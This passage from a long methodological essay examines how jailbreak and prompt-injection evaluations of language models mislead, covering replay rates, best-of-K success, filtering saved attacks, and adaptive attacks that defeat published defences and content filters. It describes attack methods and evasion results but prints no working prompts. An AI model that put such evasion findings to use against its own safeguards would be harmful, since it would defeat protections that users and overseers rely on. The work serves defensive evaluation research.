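replay rate = E[p] + Var(p) / E[p],

where Var(p) is the variance of *p* across attacks. In the example this is 0.30 + 0.04 / 0.30 = 0.43. If all the attacks had the same *p*, a first success would carry no information about which were better, and the replay rate would equal the average success rate. It reaches 100% only if every attack either always works or never works. Between these extremes, filtering does find stronger attacks. In the example, the strong ones are half of those tried and 83% of those saved.

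The best-known measurement comes from *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the Best-of-N attack. The researchers stopped each search at the first version of a request that worked. When they resampled responses to the successful prompts, only about 20% were harmful. A defence that does nothing would therefore seem to block about 80% of attacks on such a set. The researchers read every output that the grader had flagged during the search, so false positives are unlikely to explain most of the drop. They tested leading 2024 models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the rate on current models may differ.

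How far attacks differ in *p* depends on the model. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, tested open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, mostly by making 100 noisy variants of each harmful request and collecting 300 responses to each variant. Biroli describes the variants' success probabilities with a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, *a* and *b*. For this distribution the average is a / (a + b) and the replay rate is

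(a + 1) / (a + b + 1).

With Biroli's average fitted values, these formulas give a mean success probability of about 8% and a replay rate of about 40% for Llama-3.1-8B. For Gemma-2-9B, they give about 5% and 7%. The replay rates are so far apart because success probability varies widely between variants on Llama, so one success identifies a good variant, while on Gemma it is nearly the same for all of them and a success is mostly luck. A researcher therefore can't infer the replay rate from the average success rate alone.

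### Why a longer search admits weaker attacks

Many teams give each attack several tries and keep it if any of them succeeds. With *K* tries, an attack enters the file with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. Using this as the weight for each attack gives

replay rate = E[p × (1 − (1 − p)^K)] / E[1 − (1 − p)^K].

With *K* = 1 this is the earlier formula. In the example of weak and strong attacks, more tries have this effect:

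| Tries per attack | Share of attacks saved | Weak attacks among those saved | Replay rate | Apparent blocking by a useless defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 17% | 43% | 57% |
| 3 | 57% | 24% | 41% | 59% |
| 10 | 83% | 39% | 34% | 66% |
| 100 | 100% | 50% | 30% | 70% |

A strong attack is almost certain to succeed at least once in ten tries, so further tries add few strong attacks to the recorded successes. A weak attack has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries and is nearly certain to do so in a hundred. With enough tries, every attack that can ever work is recorded as a success, and strong attacks are no more likely to be selected than weak ones.

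The replay rate falls more steeply when most attacks are very weak. Suppose 90% of attacks work once in a thousand attempts and 10% work half the time. If each attack is tried once, the replay rate is 49%. With 1,000 tries each, it drops below 8%, because 85% of the saved attacks are very weak.

Best-of-N differs slightly because it tries a new version of the prompt each time and saves the one that worked. Each saved prompt has succeeded on its only try, so the first formula applies to the versions of any one request. But a longer search also succeeds on harder requests, where even the better versions rarely work, which lowers the replay rate in the same way.

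### Comparing one attempt with hundreds

Studies often report one-shot success and best-of-K success under the same name, attack success rate (ASR). Chouldechova and colleagues reexamined a 2023 comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat. Generation Exploitation, which varies the sampling settings and leaves the request unchanged, had an ASR over requests of 0.89, while GCG, the gradient-based search, had one of 0.31.

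Generation Exploitation sampled 392 responses per request, eight at each of 49 settings. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and the grader then judged it. GCG ran for 500 steps on each request, but the grader judged only one response, to the final prompt. If each response to a request has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 responses is 98%. The two attacks' success rates therefore can't show which attack is better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest testing 392 of the 500 prompts that GCG produced.

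A repeat of the experiment sampled 49 responses to each request at every setting. On the 13B model, one-shot attack success rate (ASR) stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, while best-of-49 ASR rose with temperature. Higher temperatures lowered *p*, the chance that a single response succeeds, for many requests but raised it for others from near zero to slightly above it. On the 7B model, one-shot ASR also rose more clearly with temperature.

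An extreme invented case shows how two settings with the same one-shot ASR can give very different results under repetition:

| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Success probability | 1 on a fifth of requests, 0 on the rest | 0.2 on every request |
| One-shot ASR | 20% | 20% |
| Best-of-49 ASR | 20% | almost 100% |
| Replay rate | 100% | 20% |

Setting B looks far more dangerous by best-of-49, but a file of single successes collected under it would mostly fail on replay.

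In a third test, Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 requests to Llama 2 7B Chat without a jailbreak and sampled 50 responses to each at temperature 2.0. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. In a large published comparison, the best of 17 jailbreaks had an ASR of 88% on the same model with about 50 attempts, and most of the others were below 60%. The graders differed, so the 83% and 88% aren't directly comparable. Some of the requests also weren't clearly harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests about political activities. The result is still a good reason to ask whether an elaborate jailbreak adds anything beyond what repeated sampling achieves.

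Nguyen and colleagues found a smaller effect at an ordinary temperature of 0.8. They gave Llama 2 7B 50 unchanged harmful requests. With one response per request, there were no successes according to any of the three graders. With 100 responses per request, the attack succeeded on every request according to a search for refusal phrases, on 80% according to a trained classifier, and on 50% according to a language model with the StrongREJECT instructions. An informal check by hand found successes on about 42%. Grader errors therefore explain much of the 100% result, but repetition alone still seems to have produced real harmful answers to a substantial share of requests.

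These Llama 2 results show how the number of attempts can distort a comparison, but they are weak evidence about how often repeating an unchanged prompt jailbreaks a model released in 2026. Varying the prompt already helped a lot in 2024, when Hughes and colleagues compared 500 varied prompts with 500 repetitions of the plain request on three leading models. The varied prompts succeeded on 3.5 to 22 times as many requests.

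Changing the number of attempts can also reverse a ranking. Nguyen and colleagues tested two attacks on Vicuna-7B. An attack that uses fictional scenarios was allowed one response per request and scored 32%, while an attack that rewrites the request was allowed up to 25 and scored 64%. When both were allowed at most five responses, the scenario attack scored 66% and the rewriting attack 16%. The second test also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

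### Requiring an attack to succeed repeatedly

Monteuuis and colleagues proposed a stricter test, in which a jailbreak counts only if it passes *k* evaluations in a row. An attack with success probability *p* passes this test with probability p^k, so the expected ASR is E[p^k]. They tested Best-of-N, PAIR, TAP (which explores several lines of rewriting at once) and Crescendo (which spreads the request over a conversation) on five open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using two sizes of Llama Guard 3 as graders.

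According to the abstract, the attack success rate fell by up to 30 percentage points when a prompt had to succeed more than once. In the detailed results, it fell by 12 to 24 points when the number of required successes rose from one to ten, across 11 combinations of attack, model and grader. PAIR, for example, fell from 96% to 80%. The ranking of the attacks did not change.

But these drops come from the grader. Like the target model, Llama Guard can sample its output, so it can give the same response different verdicts. When Monteuuis and colleagues set the grader's temperature to 0, requiring ten successes instead of one didn't change the ASR in any combination. When they raised it to 1, Crescendo's ASR under the ten-success rule fell from 86% to 32%. The study shows that a recorded success can depend on chance in the grading, but it doesn't measure how often a model would produce another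 harmful response. The 20% from Hughes and colleagues is better evidence on that.

Rerunning an attack draws both a new response and a new verdict on it, and the *p* in the formulas covers chance in both. Setting the grader's temperature to 0 removes the randomness in its verdicts, but the grader can still make the same mistake every time.

The size of the drops is also uncertain. The main text describes ten prompts, while an appendix gives 1,000. The percentages quoted above are all even numbers, as they would be with ten prompts and five runs each. With 50 runs, an ASR of 80% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 67% to 89%. The true uncertainty is larger because runs that share a prompt are not independent.

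Monteuuis and colleagues also applied the rule when deciding which attacks to save. Requiring ten successes instead of one at that stage raised the ASR in the later ten-success test by 12 to 30 percentage points. A stricter rule for saving attacks makes the saved set more repeatable, but it can discard most of the attacks. In the invented example with *p* = 0.1 and *p* = 0.5, requiring two successes in a row raises the replay rate from 43% to 48% and keeps 13% of attacks. Requiring ten raises it to 50% and keeps about one attack in 2,000. The replay rate can't go higher because even the strong attacks fail half the time.

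### When one success is enough

A low replay rate is no obstacle for many attackers, because someone who wants dangerous instructions needs the model to write them only once. Trying again is also often cheap. Hughes and colleagues spent $9 on a run against GPT-4o with 100 attempts per request, and the attack succeeded on half of the requests.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* that the chance of at least one success in many attempts (best-of-*K* success with a large *K*) reflects real risk better than the chance of success on a single attempt. On GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to the text worked less often on a single attempt than jailbreaks written by a model trained for the task, but had overtaken them by 15 attempts. Comparing the attacks on single attempts would have identified the wrong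 one as the greater threat to a model that faces persistent attackers.

Treating failed attacks as permanent failures can also understate risk. A simple way to predict the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is to run 100 attempts per request, take the observed success rate as *p*, and calculate 1 − (1 − p)^1000. This gives a prediction of zero for any request with no successes. But if the true *p* is 0.5%, there is a 61% chance that all 100 attempts fail and less than a 1% chance that all 1,000 do. Across 12 combinations of attack, model and grader, the simple method missed the true rate by 12.0 percentage points on average. Feng and colleagues fitted a beta distribution to all the requests, including those with no successes, and cut the average error to 1.7 points. Biroli disputes the exact curve that this method implies for very large numbers of attempts, but also includes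 the requests with no successes in the fit.

Best-of-*K* is thus a legitimate measure as long as a study states *K* and uses the same *K* for everything it compares. Nguyen and colleagues recommend sampling as many responses to the plain request as to the attack, at the same settings, and also reporting a single-attempt baseline. Even with equal numbers of responses, GCG takes more effort than the plain request because it does a great deal of computing before it sends its final prompt. Beyer and colleagues point out that a provider could notice and block a long run of nearly identical prompts, so a realistic *K* also depends on the provider.

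Replay tests of defences often break the matching rule without anyone noticing. If a team finds its attacks with up to 10,000 attempts per request and then reruns each saved prompt once behind a new defence, the fall in success reflects both the defence and the reduction in attempts.

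## Measuring a defence on attacks that beat the undefended model

Researchers often test a defence by collecting attacks that beat an undefended model and rerunning them with the defence in place. An attack can fail on the undefended model but succeed with the defence. This test can't find such attacks, because it leaves out every attack that failed on the undefended model.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 attacks beat the undefended model. The defence stops 80 of those 100, but 30 attacks that had failed now succeed. (The numbers are invented, and for the moment each attack gives the same result every time.)

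| | Succeeds with the defence | Fails with the defence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds without the defence | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Fails without the defence | 30 | 870 | 900 |
| All attacks | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The defence reduces successes from 100 to 20 (80%) on the 100 saved attacks, but only from 100 to 50 (50%) on all 1,000. Of the 50 attacks that succeed against the defended model, 30 are ones the team discarded.

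Write *a* for the success rate on the undefended model, *b* for the share of former successes that the defence stops, and *n* for the share of former failures that now succeed. Then

reduction on all attacks = b − n × (1 − a) / a.

In the example this is 80% − 3.3% × 9 = 50%. Testing on the filtered set measures only *b* and misses the second term. That term grows as *a* shrinks, so the error is largest on models that are already hard to break. If attacks succeed 1% of the time, a defence that stops 80% of the old successes but lets through 1% of the old failures raises the total number of successes by 19%, while tests on the filtered set would still show an 80% reduction.

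### Which defences can create new successes

A filter that only blocks can't make a fixed prompt succeed if it failed on the undefended model, because the model receives either the same prompt as before or nothing. Defences that rewrite the prompt, add text to it or retrain the model can, because they change the model's input or how it responds. For example, a rewriting step might tidy up a request that had been too garbled for the model to follow.

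Few measurements of this exist. The most useful are in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026), which tested 15 defences alone and in combination. One of them, Defensive Prompt Patch, adds protective text to the end of the user's prompt. With this defence in place, the success rate of ReNeLLM, an attack in which a language model rewrites the harmful request, rose from 59.75% to 68.25% of runs on Vicuna-7B and from 63.25% to 70.25% on GPT-3.5. These increases mean that new successes outnumbered the attacks the defence stopped.

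Some of the rise is probably chance. With a perplexity filter in place, the success rate of an attack with a fixed template went from 74.2% to 77.8% on Vicuna, and a filter that only blocks prompts can't have caused that increase. ReNeLLM's success rate rose by 3.25 to 4.5 points behind two such filters. It was another 2.5 to 5.25 points higher with Defensive Prompt Patch, which suggests that the patch created some successes but doesn't establish it. Luo and Han report only overall rates, so a defence that lowered the rate may also have created some successes, hidden by the larger number of attacks it blocked.

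Retraining can have a much larger effect. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that one-shot persuasion attacks succeeded 0.42% of the time on Fable 5 and 7.63% after a minor update. If the prompts were the same both times, at least 94% of the later successes came from prompts that had failed before, which a set filtered on the earlier model would have excluded.

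Chance alone also makes some attacks that failed on the undefended model succeed on the defended one. In the earlier example of weak and strong attacks, a defence that does nothing seems to block 170 of the 300 saved attacks, but 170 of the 700 attacks that failed the first time would succeed on the second run. Over all 1,000 attacks, the two errors cancel and the total stays at 300 successes, which correctly shows that the defence has no effect.

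### Saved attacks and attackers who adapt

An attacker targeting an undefended model can stop searching as soon as the model complies, and has no reason to evade a filter. A static test reruns such attacks unchanged on the defended model, so it gives little evidence of how well the defence would withstand adaptive attacks, which attackers develop against the defence itself.

Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, measured the difference by changing one rule in the rewriting attack TAP. The target was Mistral-7B and the defence was OpenAI's moderation service. In the standard version, the search stopped when the grader, GPT-4, gave a response the top score. In the adaptive version, the response also had to pass the filter.

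| Test | Success rate | Reduction credited to the filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 97.6% | |
| Filter, standard search | 28.4% | 71% |
| Filter, adaptive search | 88.3% | 10% |

With the filter, the adaptive search took 3.42 iterations on average instead of 2.03, an increase of about 70%. Xin and colleagues conclude that filters meaningfully increase the effort an attack takes, but that many extra iterations is a modest obstacle for an automated search. They call the experiment preliminary, and it covers one attack, one model and one filter.

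Keeping the failed attacks does not solve this problem. *EvoDefense* (2026) describes generating attacks for an undefended model and then applying them to the same model with a defence. On Qwen-7B-Chat, success rates were 39.7% to 59.1% without the defence and at most 8.1% with it. The undefended rates are well below 100%, so the set apparently included failed attacks, but the attacks were still generated before the defence was added. *EvoDefense* reports a separate adaptive test for that reason.

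Researchers had seen the gap by 2024. In *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked whether any defence could stop a model from giving serious help with bomb-making, a much narrower task than blocking all harmful output. They gathered 321 existing jailbreaks from two public collections. None worked on the Claude 3 models, GPT-4o or GPT-4 Turbo, and about 4% to 7% worked on two versions of GPT-3.5. They then wrote a new attack by hand and adjusted it for each model. It succeeded in at least 20% of tries on each of these models, though they made only ten tries per model.

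They also trained three versions of GPT-3.5 on 3,725 saved attacks. All three resisted the 321 jailbreaks, but the handwritten attack still worked on them in 10% to 60% of tries. Every defence in the study failed against at least one kind of attack.

The study also gives a good reason for keeping old attacks. The team's own classifier withstood thousands of automated adaptive attacks, but one of the 321 saved jailbreaks consistently broke it.

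### The Attacker Moves Second

The largest demonstration is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025), by a group that included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Some add instructions to the prompt, some train the model on known attacks, some filter text, and some rely on a secret check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. Most of the original papers reported attack success rates near zero, measured with saved attacks or with general-purpose automated attacks that had little computing power. When the group developed attacks against each defence, those attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, one of the training defences, rose from 2% to 96%.

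For some of the defences, Nasr and colleagues also ran both kinds of test on undefended models. The static test used one fixed attack template from AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents performing office and travel tasks. The adaptive test was an automated search with up to 800 queries per case. The table gives success rates for two of their four models:

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
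|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks which text to trust) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON (secret check) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |

On Gemini, PIGuard and MELON look perfect in the static test, but the adaptive search beats them in most cases. On GPT-5 Mini, static attacks have a 0% success rate against every defence and also against the undefended model, so this result gives no information about the defences.

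The undefended row also qualifies the headline result. Spotlighting cut the success rate of adaptive attacks on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%, and PIGuard cut it to 49%. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence isn't robust if any adaptive attack defeats it, and they deliberately gave the attacker generous resources. Both defences fail by that standard, but within 800 queries each stopped a substantial share of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

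The group also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. At least one participant succeeded on each of the 29 combinations of task, model and defence that participants and the automated search both attacked. The search succeeded on 69% of them, and the best participant who tried all 29 succeeded on 75%.

For five defences, the organisers set the same task with and without the defence and published the share of submissions that succeeded. That share was higher with the defence in 17 of the 30 comparisons. Differences in who took part probably explain this better than attacks succeeding because of the defence, since two of the five defences are filters that only block, and the share still rose in nine of their twelve comparisons. People chose which challenges to attempt and how often to submit, and a prize for the shortest successful text encouraged them to resubmit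 attacks that already worked. An undefended baseline is a good control only if the attempts made with and without the defence are comparable.

Adaptive attacks can be weaker than static ones, so it makes sense to run both. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new prompt injections for each defence, found that its attacks sometimes did worse than a fixed template, mainly against defences that the template already beat. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, recommends using both adaptive attacks and held-out ones, meaning attacks the defence's developers did not use, because the two test different things.

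Results for these 12 defences may not extend to defences that restrict an agent's actions from outside the model. Nasr and colleagues left out systems that plan every step before reading untrusted text, because their attack was bound to fail in most of the chosen tasks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the usual tests of such systems also rely on attacks that predate the defence, but it does not show that these systems would fail in the same way as the 12 defences.

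### Attacks against a full pipeline

Xin and colleagues added the adaptive TAP test to their study of content filters after posting a version without it in December 2025. Their main experiment tests known jailbreaks against filters that check both the prompt and the response, as filters would in many real products. It covers 417 harmful requests, ten attacks, seven models and six filters.

The main tables include every request, whether or not the attack worked on the model, so they avoid success filtering. But their pass rate is the share of requests for which the filter flagged neither the prompt nor the response, so it can include attacks that the model refused. The DeepInception attack never succeeded on Qwen2.5-7B, yet 27% of its attempts passed OpenAI's moderation service.

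Xin and colleagues conclude that filters are effective because pass rates are mostly well below the attacks' success rates without a filter. The number a defender needs is the share of attacks that both pass and work. The tables don't give it, but they do limit it:

- it can't exceed the pass rate or the success rate, whichever is smaller;
- it can't be less than the pass rate plus the success rate minus 100%.

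For PAIR on Mistral-7B with OpenAI's filter, the success rate was 94% and the pass rate was 18%, so between 12% and 18% of attacks both succeeded and passed the filter. For PAIR on Llama-2-7B, the rates were 25% and 41%, so the share that did both could be anywhere from 0% to 25%. The tables therefore support the conclusion well for models that are easy to break, but poorly for models that usually refuse.

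The higher pass rates for the Llama models can't support Xin and colleagues' claim that successful jailbreaks of these models are harder to detect. A model that refuses more often produces more harmless responses, which an output filter ought to let through.

The researchers separated successful attacks from failed ones only for Mistral-7B. With ReNeLLM, the moderation service flagged the prompt in about 38% of successes and 13% of failures, while Llama Guard flagged 88% and 69%. The filters may have flagged fewer failures because some of the rewritten prompts were no longer harmful. Here, testing only on successes makes the filters look slightly better than testing on all attacks (38% against 34% for the moderation service, and 88% against 85% for Llama Guard). The chart shows a difference in the same direction for another attack, DrAttack, but its totals disagree with the main table.

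The abstract's statement that at least one filter can detect nearly every technique is also weaker than it sounds, because one of the six filters, PromptGuard, flagged every harmless request in a separate test.

### Choosing attack methods by their success

In CASCADE, the selection happens earlier, when Luo and Han choose their attack methods. They ran 19 methods on six undefended models, from Vicuna to Claude Sonnet 4, and kept five that worked well. They then tested the defences only on Vicuna and GPT-3.5, partly because high success rates there leave more room for a defence to show an effect.

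After that point, Luo and Han excluded nothing. They ran each of the five methods on all 100 harmful requests, with the same number of queries as before, and reported the results alongside an undefended baseline. The reported reduction therefore accounts for any request on which a method failed against the undefended model but succeeded against the defended one. The design can't find a method that is weak against the undefended model but strong against a particular defence. Luo and Han acknowledge this, but argue that choosing attacks to suit each defence would look like cherry-picking and that testing every attack on every defence would cost too much.

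The choice of models makes the selection harder to interpret. Luo and Han dropped three methods that ask the model to adopt a persona, because these did worse than the plain request on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. But the same three methods had succeeded on 95% to 100% of requests on Vicuna, the model they used to test the defences. The study therefore doesn't show how well the defences stop these methods. Vicuna also answered 98 of the 100 plain requests at least once in 80 tries, so a jailbreak was rarely necessary to get an answer.

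The combination recommended for high-security systems cut attack success by an average of 97.4% on the two older models. It did about as well on two newer ones, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with a mostly different set of 200 requests. But the average gives each attack equal weight, however rarely it works. On GPT-5.4 mini, the DSN attack succeeded on 4 of the 200 requests without a defence and on 1 with a lighter combination of filters. That 75% reduction counts as much as the reduction for an attack that succeeded on 148 requests without a defence. The cheapest combination reduced attack success by an average of 90.4% on the same model, but ReNeLLM still succeeded on 21.5% of requests against it.

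The results are good evidence that these combinations stop many of the attacks produced by five known methods, on old models and small new ones. They provide little evidence about an attacker who knows which filters are in place. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) also studies combined defences, but measures every result against an attacker who knows the defence.

### When filtering flatters a defence and when it penalises one

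Testing the defence on only the 100 saved attacks in the opening example overstates both the reduction in attack success and the success rate that remains. The reduction is 80% on the saved attacks but 50% on the full set, so a team that reports it will make its defence look too effective. The remaining success rate is 20% on the saved attacks but 5% on the full set, so a team that reports that rate instead will make its defence look too weak.

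If results don't vary between runs, the filtered reduction can never be smaller than the full one, because dropping attacks that failed on the undefended model can only hide new successes. The filtered success rate is higher unless the defence lets through a larger share of the former failures than of the former successes. If the defence is a filter that only blocks, there are no new successes and both sets give the same reduction.

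Attacks that fail by chance on replay make the defence look even more effective than it is, as does any overlap between the grader and the defence. Wang and colleagues used human graders because a program that both defines success and acts as the filter would block every success by construction. The same bias arises, to a lesser degree, when one company's classifier picks the attacks and a closely related one blocks them.

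Selection can also exaggerate how badly a defence does against adaptive attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that, averaged over several defences on Qwen3-4B, the highest success rate rose from 21.7% with static attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. Because adaptive attacks are resource-intensive, the researchers ran them on only 40 cases per model, which they chose because they were vulnerable. Some of the 20-point gap may come from that choice.

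*AlcaTRAz* (2026) scored the harmfulness of responses under 23 attack conditions. Without a defence, median scores ranged from 4 or below to the maximum of 10. An overall rate would depend on the mix of weak and strong attacks, so *AlcaTRAz* reports each family of attacks separately.

### The case for filtering and the control it needs

*AutoDojo*'s static attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, so its success rate was also near zero with every defence. At 0.3%, running 1,000 attacks through each of ten defences would take 10,000 runs to show what happened to about three attacks. Testing only the attacks that beat the undefended model limits the runs to cases where a defence could make a difference. For filters that only block attacks, it also gives the correct reduction in success rate, apart from random variation.

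Researchers can correct for chance by rerunning the saved attacks on both the undefended and defended models, with the same number of tries, and comparing the results. Suppose 70 of the 100 saved attacks succeed again without the defence and 20 succeed with it. The measured reduction is 80% in the original test, but 50 / 70, or 71%, in the controlled one.

*What Victims Take Away* (2026) offers a similar comparison from a contest in which players attack one another's defences. Many players changed their defence after a successful attack, and the exact text of that attack then succeeded 36% of the time. It had succeeded 86% of the time before the change, so its success rate fell by 58%, rather than the 64% found by assuming that it would otherwise always have worked. The success rate of other attacks from the same family fell from 54% to 24% against the player who had made the change, but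 only from 30% to 28% against other players over the same periods. If the attackers had become weaker, their success rate would probably have fallen against the other players too. The comparison relies mostly on heavily used attack families, so the effect may differ for rarer ones.

The defence must also have the same information on both sides of a comparison. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) kept the attack, prompts, defence and grader fixed and changed only the text available to the defence during scoring. The defence had a significant benefit in three of four comparisons when given one text and in none when given another, a problem that a stronger attack would not have exposed.

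Rerunning the kept attacks on the undefended model corrects for luck among them. In the opening example, however, rerunning the 100 kept attacks can't reveal the 30 new successes, because those come from the 900 attacks that the team discarded.

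## Benchmarks assembled from attacks that worked

The team in that example could publish its 100 saved attacks as a benchmark, a fixed test for other researchers to run on other models. Three large benchmarks of attacks on AI agents began in much this way, each with a contest in which people tried to break models. Two were public, and the third was a closed trial.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the Agent Red Teaming (ART) contest of March and April 2025, in which nearly 2,000 people attacked 22 models in 44 scenarios. In one scenario, they tried to make a medical clerk agent disclose another patient's records. Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Agent Backbones*, built Backbone Breaker (b3) from the closed trial of an online game with ten scenarios. In the trial, 947 recruited players each attacked one of seven models. The newest benchmark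 comes from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a competition that Dziemian and colleagues described in March 2026.

| | ART | b3 | Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | about 1,800,000 | 194,331 | 271,588 |
| Successes | about 62,000 | 10,935 | 8,648 |
| Successes as a share of attempts | 3.4% | 5.6% | 3.2% |
| Attacks kept | 4,700 | 210 | 2,679 |
| Attacks kept as a share of successes | 8% | 2% | 31% |

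The number of attempts for b3 is the number of unique attacks, while for the Arena it is the number of chats. Gray Swan (2025), the company that ran both ART and the Arena, published the rounded ART totals.

### How each team chose its attacks

The ART organisers regraded the successful attacks with a second, stricter grader, because the contest's own graders had accepted some responses that only technically met a rule. In one scenario the agent had to break a ban on writing French, and a response that repeated a single French loanword 100 times passed. The stricter grader has instructions to give the lower score when in doubt. The organisers then took up to five attacks for each pair of scenario and model. With 44 scenarios and 22 models, the maximum was 220 attacks per model, or 4,840 in total. They ended up with 4,700, so most models must have supplied close to 220.

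Dziemian and colleagues took up to nine successful attacks per pair, but pairs involving robust models often had fewer than nine. The benchmark contains 344 attacks that worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44 that worked on Claude Opus 4.5, a ratio of about 8 to 1. The cap still reduced the imbalance, since the competition produced roughly 1,670 successful attacks on Gemini and roughly 60 on Opus, a ratio of about 28 to 1.

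In most Arena scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and then wrote a reply that gave the user no sign of it. About 16% of attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro led to the harmful action, and about 53% of those also met the concealment requirement. On Opus 4.5, only 24% of the harmful actions met it. The remaining attacks were not counted as successes, even though they made the agent act against its user.

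The b3 team scored each output from 0 to 1 on how closely it matched the attacker's goal. It calculated most scores by comparing words, since players might have learned to fool a language model grader. An attack succeeded in the game if it scored above 0.75. The team reran all 10,935 successful attacks on all seven models and averaged each attack's scores. Each of the ten scenarios came in three versions with different defences, and the team kept the seven best attacks for each version, for a total of 210.

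Those 210 attacks have a mean score of 0.56, while the weaker set the team released publicly has a mean of 0.18. If the 0.56 comes from the same runs the team used to choose the attacks, some of the difference is luck, though averaging over seven models should keep that part small.

Averaging over models favours attacks that work on many models. An attack that scores 1 on the hardest model and 0 on the other six averages 0.14, so it ranks below an attack that scores 0.5 on all seven. There is good reason to select this way, because a single model is an unreliable guide to how strong an attack is. *DecisionRobust* (2026), a benchmark for AI decision models, ran the same 3,932 altered inputs on six models. The attack method that did best on the model used to develop the inputs also did best on the other five, but by a much smaller margin, and two other methods worked better on one of the other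 models than on the development model. But because b3 chose its attacks for working on several models, their success across models can't show how well a typical attack transfers.

### Several success rates for the same model

The choice of denominator can change a headline rate before anyone builds a benchmark. The Arena's rate is 3.2% of chats but 12.8% of submissions, and the two denominators are easy to confuse. The paper's table of attack strategies labels its counts as submissions, but one strategy's count is 138,511, about twice the number of submissions in the whole competition. The counts must refer to chats, which also fits the table's success rates of 1.6% to 4.3%.

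ART has a similar discrepancy. Gray Swan gives success rates of 1.47% to 6.49% for individual models, while the paper's table of policy violations gives an overall average of 12.7%. No average of the individual models' rates can reach 12.7%, so the table must use a different denominator or weight the scenarios differently. In his talk *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou puts the rate at one violation in every 25 chats, or 4%.

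Selecting the successes then raises the rates much further. For two of the Arena's models, the published figures are:

| Measure | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Successes as a share of competition chats | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Share of 37 scenarios with at least one success | 35% | 100% |
| Success rate on the 2,679 benchmark attacks | 2.5% | 45% |

Attacks succeed against both models about five times as often on the benchmark as in the competition. Dziemian and colleagues expected this, because every benchmark attack had already succeeded against at least one model, while the competition rate also includes failed attempts.

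The models also ranked differently on the benchmark. Gemini 2.5 Pro was by far the most vulnerable model in the competition, but Qwen3 VL 235B (53%) and Nova 1 Premier (51%) did worse on the benchmark. One likely reason is that contestants could tailor their attacks to Gemini, whereas 87% of the benchmark attacks were developed against other models. Another likely reason is that the benchmark has a smaller share of computer-use scenarios, in which an agent works with a screen, mouse and keyboard. Gemini was weakest in these scenarios, where 16.2% of attempts succeeded. They account for only 230 benchmark attacks, or 9%, but the published confidence intervals imply that they made up about 18% of competition attempts.

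The benchmark also tests models on attacks that had already succeeded against them. When Dziemian and colleagues reran the attacks, at least half of those collected from the Claude and GPT models worked again on the same model, about the same replay rate as for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Nova 1 Premier and Qwen3. Opus 4.5's replay rate is at least 100 times its success rate per chat. By the replay formula, this means that a few attacks work on Opus reliably and almost all the others never do.

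Opus's own attacks therefore have a large effect on its score. A rate of 2.5% on 2,679 attacks is about 67 successes, and at least 22 of them came from the 44 attacks found on Opus itself. Without those 44 attacks, its rate would be 1.7% or less. Excluding Gemini 2.5 Pro's own attacks would put its rate at 37% to 44%, assuming that at least half of them worked again. Gemini 3 Pro was not in the competition, so the benchmark has no attacks found on it. It scored 16%, which is still much lower than its predecessor's corrected rate.

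The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports another set of rates for Opus 4.5, from a Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of 100 would succeed 99% of the time. The lower rate of 63% suggests that some scenarios are much easier to break than others.

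The ART results rise even more steeply. With one benchmark attack per scenario, models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios, and with ten attacks most models did so in nearly all of them. Repeated attempts account for most of this increase, since ten independent attempts with a 40% chance each will succeed at least once 99% of the time. About 97% of attempts in the contest failed. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* concludes that its attack success rates of nearly 100% reflect more than rare edge cases, but those rates apply to an attacker who already has the selected attacks and can try ten or more of them in each scenario.

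### Transfer from strong models to weak ones

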